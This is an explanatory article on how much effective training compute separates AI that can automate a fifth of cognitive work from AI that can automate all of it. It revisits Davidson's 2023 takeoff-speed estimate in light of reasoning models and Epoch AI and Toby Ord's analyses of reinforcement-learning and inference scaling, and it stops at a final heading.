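# How much compute separates partial from full automation of cognitive work: revising the estimates on the evidence of 2024–2026

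## Partial and full automation, and the compute between them

AI systems can do some of the mental work that people do for a living, and they may one day be able to do all of it. The automation gap is the ratio of the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task to the computation needed to train AI that can do a fifth of them, adjusted for better algorithms. If the gap is narrow, full automation could follow the first broad economic effects within a year or two. A wider gap would probably give the world longer to adjust, though that also depends on how quickly developers add compute.

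Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put the gap at about 10,000 times, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He called it the "effective FLOP gap" and used it to forecast "takeoff speed", the number of years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

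### Effective compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can get a better model by running more of these operations or by finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying the physical computation in a training run by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to those of a baseline year, here 2020. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10^26 physical operations in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP, the amount the same model would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

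The numbers are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, four are a factor of 10,000, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs.

This unit rests on Davidson's assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it, and that every later algorithmic discovery only reduces the amount needed. Davidson does not treat training data and practice environments as separate inputs. If full automation requires an idea that no amount of compute could replace, the gap cannot be measured in OOMs.

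### What counts as 20% of cognitive tasks

A cognitive task, in Davidson's sense, is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. That covers office work and much manual work. A plumber, for example, does cognitive tasks when he looks at a leak, listens to the pipe and decides what to do before picking up a wrench.

Tasks differ in importance, so a plain count would mean little. Davidson therefore weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020. The full text of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, contains the formula:

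weight of a task = total pay earned while doing that task ÷ total pay earned

A task's share is what everyone earns for the time they spend on it, divided by everyone's total earnings. A bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour and spends 400 hours a year reconciling accounts adds $12,000 to the earnings for that task. "20% of cognitive tasks" therefore means tasks whose shares added up to a fifth in 2020, not a fifth of occupations. Those tasks could be spread across nearly every job without making up the whole of any one.

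World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year. He admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. There is also no good way to observe the percentage directly, and a list of tasks fixed in 2020 leaves out the new work that AI creates.

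The word "readily" adds two conditions. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from the engineering and the changes to workflow that the AI needs, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority.

For example, if a publisher could connect a model to its manuscript system in three months, and the saving in staff time would exceed the cost of the connection, then AI readily performs proofreading, whether or not the publisher buys it. But if an AI can write a good presentation only from a plan in a special format, and firms would have to spend years reorganising how they plan presentations before they could supply such plans, the AI fails the test.

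Price matters little in this definition because Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than a person by the time it could do a given task, but he allowed that the first system to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run.

Performing a task is also different from automating it. An AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks automates very little if the world has only enough chips to run one copy. To "readily automate" 20% of tasks, AI needs both the ability to do them and enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. Davidson defines the gap by what AI can perform, but the takeoff times from his main simulation refer to what AI could automate. He found that the supply of chips for running AI was rarely the bottleneck, so the two measures are usually close.

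### Start point, end point, width and remaining distance

The gap starts at the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and ends at the amount needed for 100%. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, these are 10^32 and 10^36 effective FLOP, so the gap is four orders of magnitude wide.

He borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which cognitive tasks form a landscape and water slowly rises over it. Each task occupies an area proportional to its 2020 pay, and the water level is the effective compute of the best AI. The water covers a fifth of the land at the start point and all of it at the end point. The width is the rise in water level between those two points.

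Unlike the width of the gap, the remaining distance is measured from today's AI to full automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the largest training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ignoring the small gain in algorithms since 2020, that left about 11.5 OOMs to full automation, of which 7.5 lay before the start of the gap. Better models shorten the remaining distance without changing the width of the gap.

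New evidence can also change the estimated heights. The table applies four hypothetical findings, one at a time, to Davidson's figures. The first three columns of numbers are powers of ten, and the last two are OOMs.

| Case | Start point | End point | Best model | Width | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess, 2022 model | 32 | 36 | 24.5 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Best model gains 3 OOMs | 32 | 36 | 27.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
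| Every task needs 2 OOMs less than he thought | 30 | 34 | 24.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Only the easier tasks, up to the 20% mark, need 2 OOMs less | 30 | 36 | 24.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Only the hardest tasks need 2 OOMs less | 32 | 34 | 24.5 | 2 | 9.5 |

So an impressive new model is ambiguous evidence about the width of the gap. Developers may have produced it just by using more compute. If it does more than expected for its compute, the start point was probably too high, but that alone isn't enough to show that the end point should be lowered too. If the end point stays the same, the gap is wider.

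Davidson finds that if the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap between partial and full automation makes full automation arrive sooner, though the transition takes longer. This is because AI good enough to speed up research appears earlier.

### How long the crossing takes

Crossing speed is the number of OOMs of effective compute that the largest training runs gain per year. At a steady speed the arithmetic is one division:

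time to cross = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs per year

The time it takes to cross a gap depends on the growth rate as well as the gap's width. The base-10 logarithm of an annual growth factor gives the growth in OOMs per year. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.4 OOMs a year, so a gap of four OOMs takes 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 years. Growth of 12 times a year is 1.08 OOMs a year, so the same gap takes 4 ÷ 1.08, or about 3.7 years. The slower rate is close to what Davidson expected from human investment alone once training runs could no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips. The faster rate comes from a later rerun of his model with newer inputs.

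The speed of the crossing depends on how quickly three factors grow, namely spending on a training run, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. These multiply, so their OOMs add. A slide deck on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, puts growth over the preceding decade at roughly 0.5 OOM a year from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms, or about 1 OOM in all. For the crossing, it gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8. Growth in spending slows because budgets and chip supply are limited, while AI's contribution to research speeds up the other two. The deck's extreme cases range from half a year (a gap of one OOM at two OOMs a year) to 16 years (eight OOMs at half an OOM a year).

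A steady speed is only a first approximation, because AI that can do part of the work of AI research helps to produce better algorithms and chips, which help to produce AI that can do more of the research. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it will have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, and research will be moving 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it otherwise would. The speed-up then grows as AI progresses from partial to full automation.

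Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation of spending, hardware, algorithms and automation, includes this feedback. With his best-guess inputs, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with help from AI. In 10,000 runs with inputs drawn from ranges, the median crossing took about three years, and the middle 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

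The three years come from a simulation in which the median gap was 3.3 OOMs, so they shouldn't be read as "four OOMs plus feedback". The median fell to 3.3 because Davidson discarded draws which implied that the AI of the day could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Many runs also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which makes the feedback start sooner.

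### What has appeared since the estimate

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through long chains of thought before they answer. This takes much more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. Davidson had foreseen that inference compute could substitute for some training compute. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger, and he thought longer thinking might lower the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more. If so, training compute alone no longer determines what a system can do, and the amount needed for full automation depends on how long the system is allowed to think.

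Coding agents are models that use tools to write, run and correct software over many steps. Software work is paid cognitive work, so their abilities are evidence about the start point. It is also a large part of AI research, so coding agents are the most direct test so far of whether AI raises the crossing speed.

A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Researchers can compare the trend in horizons with the growth of compute, but nobody has a similar trend for the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Using horizons to estimate the compute gap between partial and full automation also requires assumptions about how much of the world's paid work consists of tasks of each length, and about whether length is what makes the remaining tasks hard. The second assumption is shaky,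 because current systems do very well on some kinds of work and badly on others that people find no harder.

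## How the 2023 estimate of four orders of magnitude was made

Davidson could not measure the gap directly because, in his judgement, no AI of the time came close to readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks. He estimated it from eight considerations, drawing a tentative takeaway from each and giving each a weight from 1 to 5. The table is based on the *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Consideration | Davidson's takeaway | Weight |
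|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Caps the gap, at about 12 OOMs on his median | 5 |
| Abilities of current AI | Start point above 10^27 effective FLOP, probably above 10^28 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 (more if the end point is high) |
| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Differences within a domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
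| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | A narrower gap, by an amount he does not state | 4 |

The cap comes from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, an earlier forecast that compares AI training with biological systems. Its median estimate for training AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold was 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson added one order of magnitude because he thought AI that can do every cognitive task would be harder to build. The two brain comparisons estimate the gap from how much ability rises with brain size. As Davidson notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, they treat intelligence as a single scale and so leave out AI's special strengths.

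### The start point

A start point of 10^27 effective FLOP would have meant a training run about 300 times larger than any in 2022. After trying OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looking at papers on how performance improves with scale, Davidson didn't think a 300-fold increase would be enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

The higher figure of 10^28 comes from a rough extrapolation. Market estimates, which he couldn't vouch for, had the value of AI doubling about every two years. The largest training runs grew by about one OOM in that time, so each doubling of value went with one OOM of compute. He supposed that the AI of 2022 could do 1% of cognitive tasks, which he considered generous. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings. At one OOM per doubling, a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have to grow to more than 3 × 10^28. The calculation leaves out better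 algorithms, which would raise the answer, and it assumes that the value gained from each OOM stays constant. If that value rises, AI would reach 20% sooner.

Both figures are lower bounds. Davidson's best guess for the start point, 10^32, is thousands of times higher. He got it by subtracting a gap of four OOMs from his end point of 10^36, not by looking at what models could do. The lower bounds alone only limit the gap to about eight or nine OOMs.

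Results from later models can test the start point. If a model trained with 10^29 effective FLOP could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, the best guess for the start point would be three orders of magnitude too high, though the floors would still hold. If a much larger model still couldn't do a fifth, the floor would rise, and the widest possible gap to a fixed end point would shrink.

### Why the hardest tasks might need far more compute

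Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is the average amount of data a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Each useful signal takes a few seconds of "thinking" when the horizon is short, but may take months of work when it is long. For a model of a given size, training compute rises in proportion to the horizon.

A year contains about 30 million seconds. If one-second horizons were enough for some paid tasks but full automation required one-year horizons, the gap would be at least 7.5 OOMs. Davidson thought the contrast would be less extreme, so he compared ten seconds with a month, which gives about five OOMs.

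Davidson gave the horizon-length argument little weight because he wasn't sure that the concept was useful, or that AI at the start point would need a very different horizon from AI at the end point. Horizon length also differs from a finished model's task horizon. A model that learned from short exercises to do month-long projects would have a long task horizon without the compute-heavy training Davidson had in mind. Such a model would be evidence against this reason for a wide gap.

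Davidson put more trust in differences between domains. AI does better at tasks that resemble its training text, have plenty of human demonstrations, or have answers that are easier to check than to produce. It also has an advantage in work that requires memorising a lot or never losing focus. It does worse when a task demands very high reliability (he contrasts driving with drafting an email) or when skills learned in simulation have to carry over to the physical world. AI might therefore do the first 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest.

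To put a number on this, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how GPT models would score on various benchmarks as they grew. On a straight-line extrapolation, the first benchmark passes 90% about four OOMs of training compute before the last. On an S-shaped curve the difference is about five. Davidson then made three adjustments:

- He dropped a text-completion benchmark, because it is almost the same as the task on which GPT models train. That left about four OOMs.
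- He took off one more OOM for Chinchilla scaling, a more efficient way of dividing compute between a larger model and more data, and for further improvements of that kind.
- He added two OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while paid work has no such filter and varies much more.

The result is about five orders of magnitude, two of which are a guess about how much more varied real work is. The extrapolations also left out the benchmark that models were doing worst on at the time.

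Reinforcement learning might widen the gap further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10^19 FLOP. So AlphaStar needed about 20,000 times as much compute, or a little over four OOMs, for a model of similar size.

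Davidson thought this was typical of reinforcement learning but hadn't checked it against other systems. If language models could do some valuable tasks and the others needed reinforcement learning at a similar size, this alone would make the gap more than four OOMs. Other differences in difficulty could widen it further, so he considered eight OOMs plausible. But some of the extra compute probably reflects AlphaStar's longer horizon, so adding the full four OOMs to the horizon-length figure would count that part twice. The rest may come from noisier data and from AlphaStar's training league, in which many versions of the system played one another.

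The comparison is also between two separate systems. Reasoning models apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned a great deal from text, and the compute used to train AlphaStar is weak evidence of how much that combination needs.

### Why partial automation might come late

The argument for a narrower gap is that AI may save little by doing part of a job if people have to spend hours preparing its inputs and fitting its outputs into the rest of the work. The presentation that AI can write only from a specially formatted plan is an example.

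Davidson illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose there are 100 small tasks in the economy and every job requires 90 of them. Employers can't use AI for any part of a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks one at a time, in random order, an average job reaches its threshold only when AI can do about 89 of the 100. Until AI nears that point, it has almost no practical use. Then nearly every job becomes partly automatable at about the same time, shortly before AI can do everything.

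This raises the start point and leaves the end point unchanged. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens the effect. He acknowledged that firms would have time to reorganise around partial automation if the crossing took decades, but he expected crossing even a wide gap to take less than 20 years.

This consideration has a weight of 4, the same as the differences between domains, but it has no number of its own. It depends heavily on how useful AI is when it can do only parts of a job. If firms already get a lot of value from such systems without much reorganisation, there is less reason to place the start point close to full automation.

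### How the considerations became four OOMs

Davidson says that one influence on his answer was a weighted average from an adjusted version of his table. The published table gives a similar figure. The weighted average of its five numerical best guesses is 4.2 OOMs if "more than 5" counts as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5, or 5 OOMs without the brain comparisons. The practical barriers then lower this figure by an unstated amount.

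Davidson settled on about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) and said he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. In his summary, he writes that a gap of less than about two OOMs seemed hard to reconcile with how AI's abilities had grown with training compute, and with the likelihood that AI would be much better at some tasks than others. A gap much wider than five seemed to conflict with how intelligence varies with brain size. So the brain comparisons affected his estimate even though he thought they underestimated the gap.

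The best guess also changes with the end point. The widths below are Davidson's, and subtraction gives the start points.

| Effective FLOP for full automation | Best-guess gap | Implied start point |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2 to 3 OOMs | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| 10^36 | About 4 OOMs | About 10^32 |
| 10^38 | 5 to 6 OOMs | 10^32 to 10^33 |

If full automation needs only 10^30 FLOP, that isn't much more than the compute used by the most capable AI that still can't automate 20% of cognitive work. If it needs 10^38 FLOP or more, the hardest tasks probably require long horizons or kinds of training that use much more compute, so Davidson gives more weight to arguments based on those requirements.

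On his own reasoning, then, evidence that full automation is closer than he thought should also narrow the gap, though by less than it lowers the end point. When the end point falls by six OOMs, from 10^36 to 10^30, the gap shrinks by only one or two and the start point falls by four or five. If the gap shrinks at a roughly even rate, lowering the end point by three OOMs should narrow the gap by between half an OOM and one OOM.

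A lower end point is good evidence for a narrower gap only while the start point can't fall much. If a model turned out to do 20% of tasks with less than 10^27 effective FLOP, the start point could fall further, and the gap wouldn't have to narrow as much.

A low end point also speeds up the crossing. Developers can raise training compute quickly by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single run, but only until that share reaches a practical limit. Davidson estimated that one to three OOMs of this growth would remain if the start point came before 2030, and one to two if it came later. One developer might then cross a gap of two OOMs almost entirely by buying and connecting more chips. Davidson also found it hard to get a crossing of more than ten years from his model unless full automation needed at least 10^38 effective FLOP.

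### Why a narrower gap can delay full automation

If the end point is fixed, a narrower gap means a higher start point, so developers wait longer for AI that can substantially help with research. The added wait can be longer than the time saved by having a narrower gap to cross.

Suppose the best model uses 10^30 effective FLOP and full automation needs 10^36. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by one OOM a year after that. If the gap between 20% and full automation is four OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. Developers reach that level in four years and full automation four years later, for a total of eight years. If the gap is two OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^34 FLOP. Developers reach that level in eight years and full automation two years later, for a total of ten. The smaller gap therefore delays full automation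 by two years, even though the transition is two years shorter.

The effect is larger in Davidson's model. When Davidson kept the compute required for full automation the same but shortened the time between partial and full automation by two years, full automation was delayed by three years. This is partly because he assumes that investment starts to grow rapidly once AI can automate 6% of tasks, and a narrower gap delays that growth too.

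This trade-off disappears if the gap narrows because the end point has fallen, since full automation is then easier and comes sooner. Readers therefore cannot infer anything about dates from a narrower gap unless they know which end moved.

The result also assumes that nothing else changes. But whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also limit how much earlier AI can help with research, in which case a wide gap would give less of a head start than the model implies.

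### Objections to the estimate

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of written comments on Davidson's draft, gives the most detailed criticism of these inputs. It starts from the landscape picture, where a task's height is the amount of compute AI needs to match economically competitive people at it. It measures the gap as the difference in height between the easiest useful task and the hardest, which is wider than Davidson's distance from 20% to 100%. Comparisons between domains measure that difference, while progress within one domain mostly doesn't.

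Davidson's within-domain evidence included the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he put at about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. He guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them. He also estimated that one to three OOMs separate an intermediate amateur Go player from the world's best.

The reviewer argues that such figures can be too high or too low. The full range of Go players is too wide, because only the very best can make a living from the game. But a figure from Go may also be too low, because Go is a single activity, and AI had already passed the best humans in some domains while still performing very poorly in others. Davidson's report accepts much of this. It cuts the Go range to 0.5–1.5 OOMs when the starting level is slightly below professional, and it treats all the within-domain figures as underestimates but still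 gives them a weight of 3.

The reviewer also objects to averaging the brain comparisons, which they regard as lower bounds at best, because lower bounds shouldn't be averaged. If one survey shows that a hill is at least 200 metres high and another that it is at least 500, the hill is at least 500 metres high, not 350. Davidson's low brain figures should therefore have had little influence once other evidence pointed to a wider gap. This seems right, and removing those figures raises the average in the table from 4.2 to 5.

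The reviewer also thought the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning could add to the spread among language tasks. If each contributes more than four OOMs, more than eight could separate the easiest language task from the hardest one that requires reinforcement learning. Davidson also makes this point, but his central estimate for differences between domains stays at five OOMs. The larger figure matters only if paid work includes those very hard tasks.

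The reviewer would rather model practical barriers as explicit delays than as a smaller gap. A smaller gap and a slow rollout both shorten the measured transition, but they lead to different dynamics. If every advance has to wait six months before anyone can use it, the delay limits how much the feedback between better AI and faster research can accelerate, which a smaller gap does not do.

Davidson lists the missing delays as a limitation, and he adjusted his personal forecast by eye to allow for them. His median for the length of the transition stayed at about three years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years in the simulation to 20.

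The reviewer also objects to the unit. Davidson treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute, but some algorithms gain more from scale than others. The reviewer cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who compared transformers, the design behind GPT models, with an older design called the LSTM. On their figures, each additional OOM of compute for a transformer was worth 1.18 OOMs for an LSTM. Over the 12 OOMs from the largest runs of 2022 to Davidson's end point, the difference would be a factor of about 150. A gap of four OOMs for the older design would be only about 3.4 OOMs for the newer one. This is one comparison between two designs, but it means the size of the gap may vary between generations of algorithms.

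The reviewer was most unsure about sudden improvements in method. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, seemed to the reviewer to change what the model was doing, so a measure of training efficiency could not capture it. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if another such trick led to full automation within a few years. If no such trick appeared and Davidson's framework held, the reviewer expected a slower transition than Davidson did, because the gap was probably wider.

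Davidson's personal forecast allows for some jumps that a narrow gap can't represent. Its 10th percentile for the length of the transition is 0.3 years, compared with 0.8 in the simulation. The reviewer also urged him to switch on a part of the model that lets extra computation at run time make up for less training, and the published summary describes the model as including this part.

In a review posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023 with Davidson's encouragement, Trent Kannegieter questions whether the end point exists. He argues that no amount of compute would let the methods of 2020 handle unfamiliar situations reliably enough for safety-critical work, because deep learning depends on correlations in its training data. Full automation would first need new ideas, and progress might pause until they were found. He adds that lawsuits, withdrawn sources and the spread of AI-generated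 text online could make good training data scarcer, a possibility Davidson's formula leaves out.

Kannegieter uses these arguments to push back the dates and doesn't offer another figure for the gap. But the gap could be wider if the missing ideas or data mainly affect the hardest tasks. AI could then still reach 20% automation on schedule, while full automation required much more compute or couldn't be reached with compute alone. His evidence came from the language models of 2023, and the weaknesses he lists include formal logic and mathematics, which developers have since trained reasoning models on directly.

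## Counting compute when models are trained to reason

On Davidson's scale, a model's ability depends on how much compute was used to train it and how good the algorithms were. That suited the language models of 2023, which learned nearly everything from one long training run on text. Reasoning models go through a second kind of training, and their results also depend on how long they reason before answering. The scale can count the compute used in both kinds of training, but not the compute used to produce an answer.

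### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

The long run on text is called pre-training. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to improve the prediction. Every token comes with a right answer, so the model gets constant feedback.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses problems that a program can mark, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding task with tests. Each round has four steps:

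1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, including its working.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores the attempts.
3. The training algorithm changes the parameters so that the text of successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely.
4. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. Training reinforces whatever behaviors tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a method that isn't working, and the model's chains of thought usually get longer.

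*How far can reasoning models scale?*, an article from the AI research institute Epoch AI, uses Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning to show how little compute this stage can take. Microsoft ran 90 rounds of 64 problems with eight attempts at each, or about 46,000 attempts. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model wrote 460 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the model has 14 billion parameters, so the total is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used to pre-train it.

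Other developers used far more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP on this stage for its model R1, or 20% of the pre-training compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of its pre-training compute, and got benchmark scores comparable to R1's. But Nvidia had first trained its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from an OpenAI model. DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore supplied part of the compute behind the Nvidia and Microsoft models' abilities, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's totals don't include it.

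### What reasoning was worth in pre-training compute

One way to put reasoning on Davidson's scale is to estimate how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of PhD-level science questions, this was about nine times the training compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model that probably preceded o1.

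Across three maths and science benchmarks, and in a similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning was therefore worth about one order of magnitude of pre-training compute, and it probably added less than 20% to the training compute. The result rests on few data points and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from.

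Epoch also tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking". Without it, the model's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about half as large on a logarithmic scale as with it, so the training and the longer thinking each contributed roughly half an OOM.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, draws a different conclusion from the same two models. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Ord compares them at equal numbers of tokens, the older model falls only slightly below the newer one's trend. He concludes that most of the gain comes from thinking longer, and that the training matters mainly because it makes long thinking productive. Ord's comparison seems to isolate the effect of the training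 better, though both comparisons rest on the assumption that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added.

The gain also varied by task. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch had results for both kinds of model. Reasoning models did much better at competition maths but hardly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at one test of creative writing. Benchmarks contain more tasks with checkable answers than ordinary jobs do, so the share of paid work that gains nothing may be larger than a tenth.

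If tasks up to the 20% mark got the full saving and the hardest tasks got none, reasoning has widened the gap by about one order of magnitude. That increase would disappear if developers found ways to train models on work that is hard to grade. Epoch cites OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad as an early attempt to do this.

### One model, several task shares

Suppose a company can run the same model for a few seconds or several hours per task. The model may perform 15% of cognitive tasks at the small budget and 25% at the large one. Whether it has reached the start point then depends on the budget.

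Let T(s, b) be the training compute needed to readily perform a share s of tasks when the system can spend an amount b of inference compute on each. The width of the gap at that budget is:

width(b) = log₁₀ T(100%, b) − log₁₀ T(20%, b)

Davidson allowed for longer thinking, which he said might lower the end point by one to three OOMs. Its effect on the gap between partial and full automation depends on which tasks benefit. Ord relies on two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, 1,000 times more inference compute would narrow the gap by two OOMs if it helped only with the hardest tasks, and widen it by two OOMs if it helped only with the easier ones.

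There is good evidence that the inference budget affects performance, at least on tests. Ord finds that 100 times more inference compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to 80%. But scores level off earlier for some combinations of model and benchmark, and nobody has measured how the share of paid work that models can do changes with the budget.

The inference budget can't grow without limit, because Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily perform only if using AI for it would be profitable. A model that needs $100 of computation to do a $30 job doesn't meet that test. Models can profitably reason for longer if the work pays more or inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. If agent capacity kept growing at that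 rate, the same number of agents could each use 100 times as much inference after about three years.

### How far each source can grow

Ord argued in October 2025 that little was left to gain from reinforcement learning without large increases in compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart for o3, the next model in the series, roughly agrees, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

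Each OOM of inference is therefore worth two of reinforcement learning. Ord combines this with the exchange rate between inference and pre-training to get the following equivalence:

2 OOMs of pre-training ≈ 3 OOMs of inference ≈ 6 OOMs of reinforcement learning

Up to GPT-4, each numbered GPT model used roughly two OOMs more pre-training compute than the one before. Ord thinks the low returns to reinforcement learning make sense because a model may generate thousands of tokens in one attempt and receive only a signal that it was right or wrong. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

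Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and with each further tenfold increase the multiplier gets closer to ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equality by July 2025. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase isn't feasible, which in his view leaves longer thinking as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

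Much of this depends on a few charts that have no numbers on their compute axes, and nearly all of them show results on a single kind of mathematics test. The figure of six OOMs also comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates, so an error in either carries over.

Ord also assumes that pre-training has stalled, which some of his critics dispute. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did as well as that trend predicted or better. On this view, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because it was half the usual step between GPT generations and because developers had found more efficient ways to improve models.

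In response to similar objections, Ord argued that a model can stay on trend in predicting text while the practical benefit of each tenfold increase in compute shrinks. The Llama comparison is a partial answer to this because it uses benchmark scores rather than prediction error, but those scores don't measure how useful the model is at work.

Another reply is that developers may find better recipes for reinforcement learning. The o1 and o3 curves describe early versions of a new technique, and companies have good reason to keep improvements secret. This is possible, but it doesn't provide an estimate to replace Ord's.

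Epoch accepts that the rapid growth in compute for reasoning training has to slow. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage, and released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs, and its growth would then slow to match theirs, about fourfold a year. Epoch also warns that developers may run short of suitable problems to train on.

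But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that tripling the compute for post-training (everything after pre-training) is at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. On Ord's exchange rate, tripling reinforcement learning compute is only as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by about 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without published compute figures from the leading companies.

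The same article explains how a better model can need less training compute. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time to work out how to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it improved a smaller model as much as it could. As a result, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

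The size of the largest training run is a poor guide to the remaining distance to full automation, as GPT-5 shows. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or 1.7 OOMs in total. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under half an OOM more. That is a gap of more than one OOM, not counting better algorithms. These totals also leave out experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

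### Faster crossing or a shorter road?

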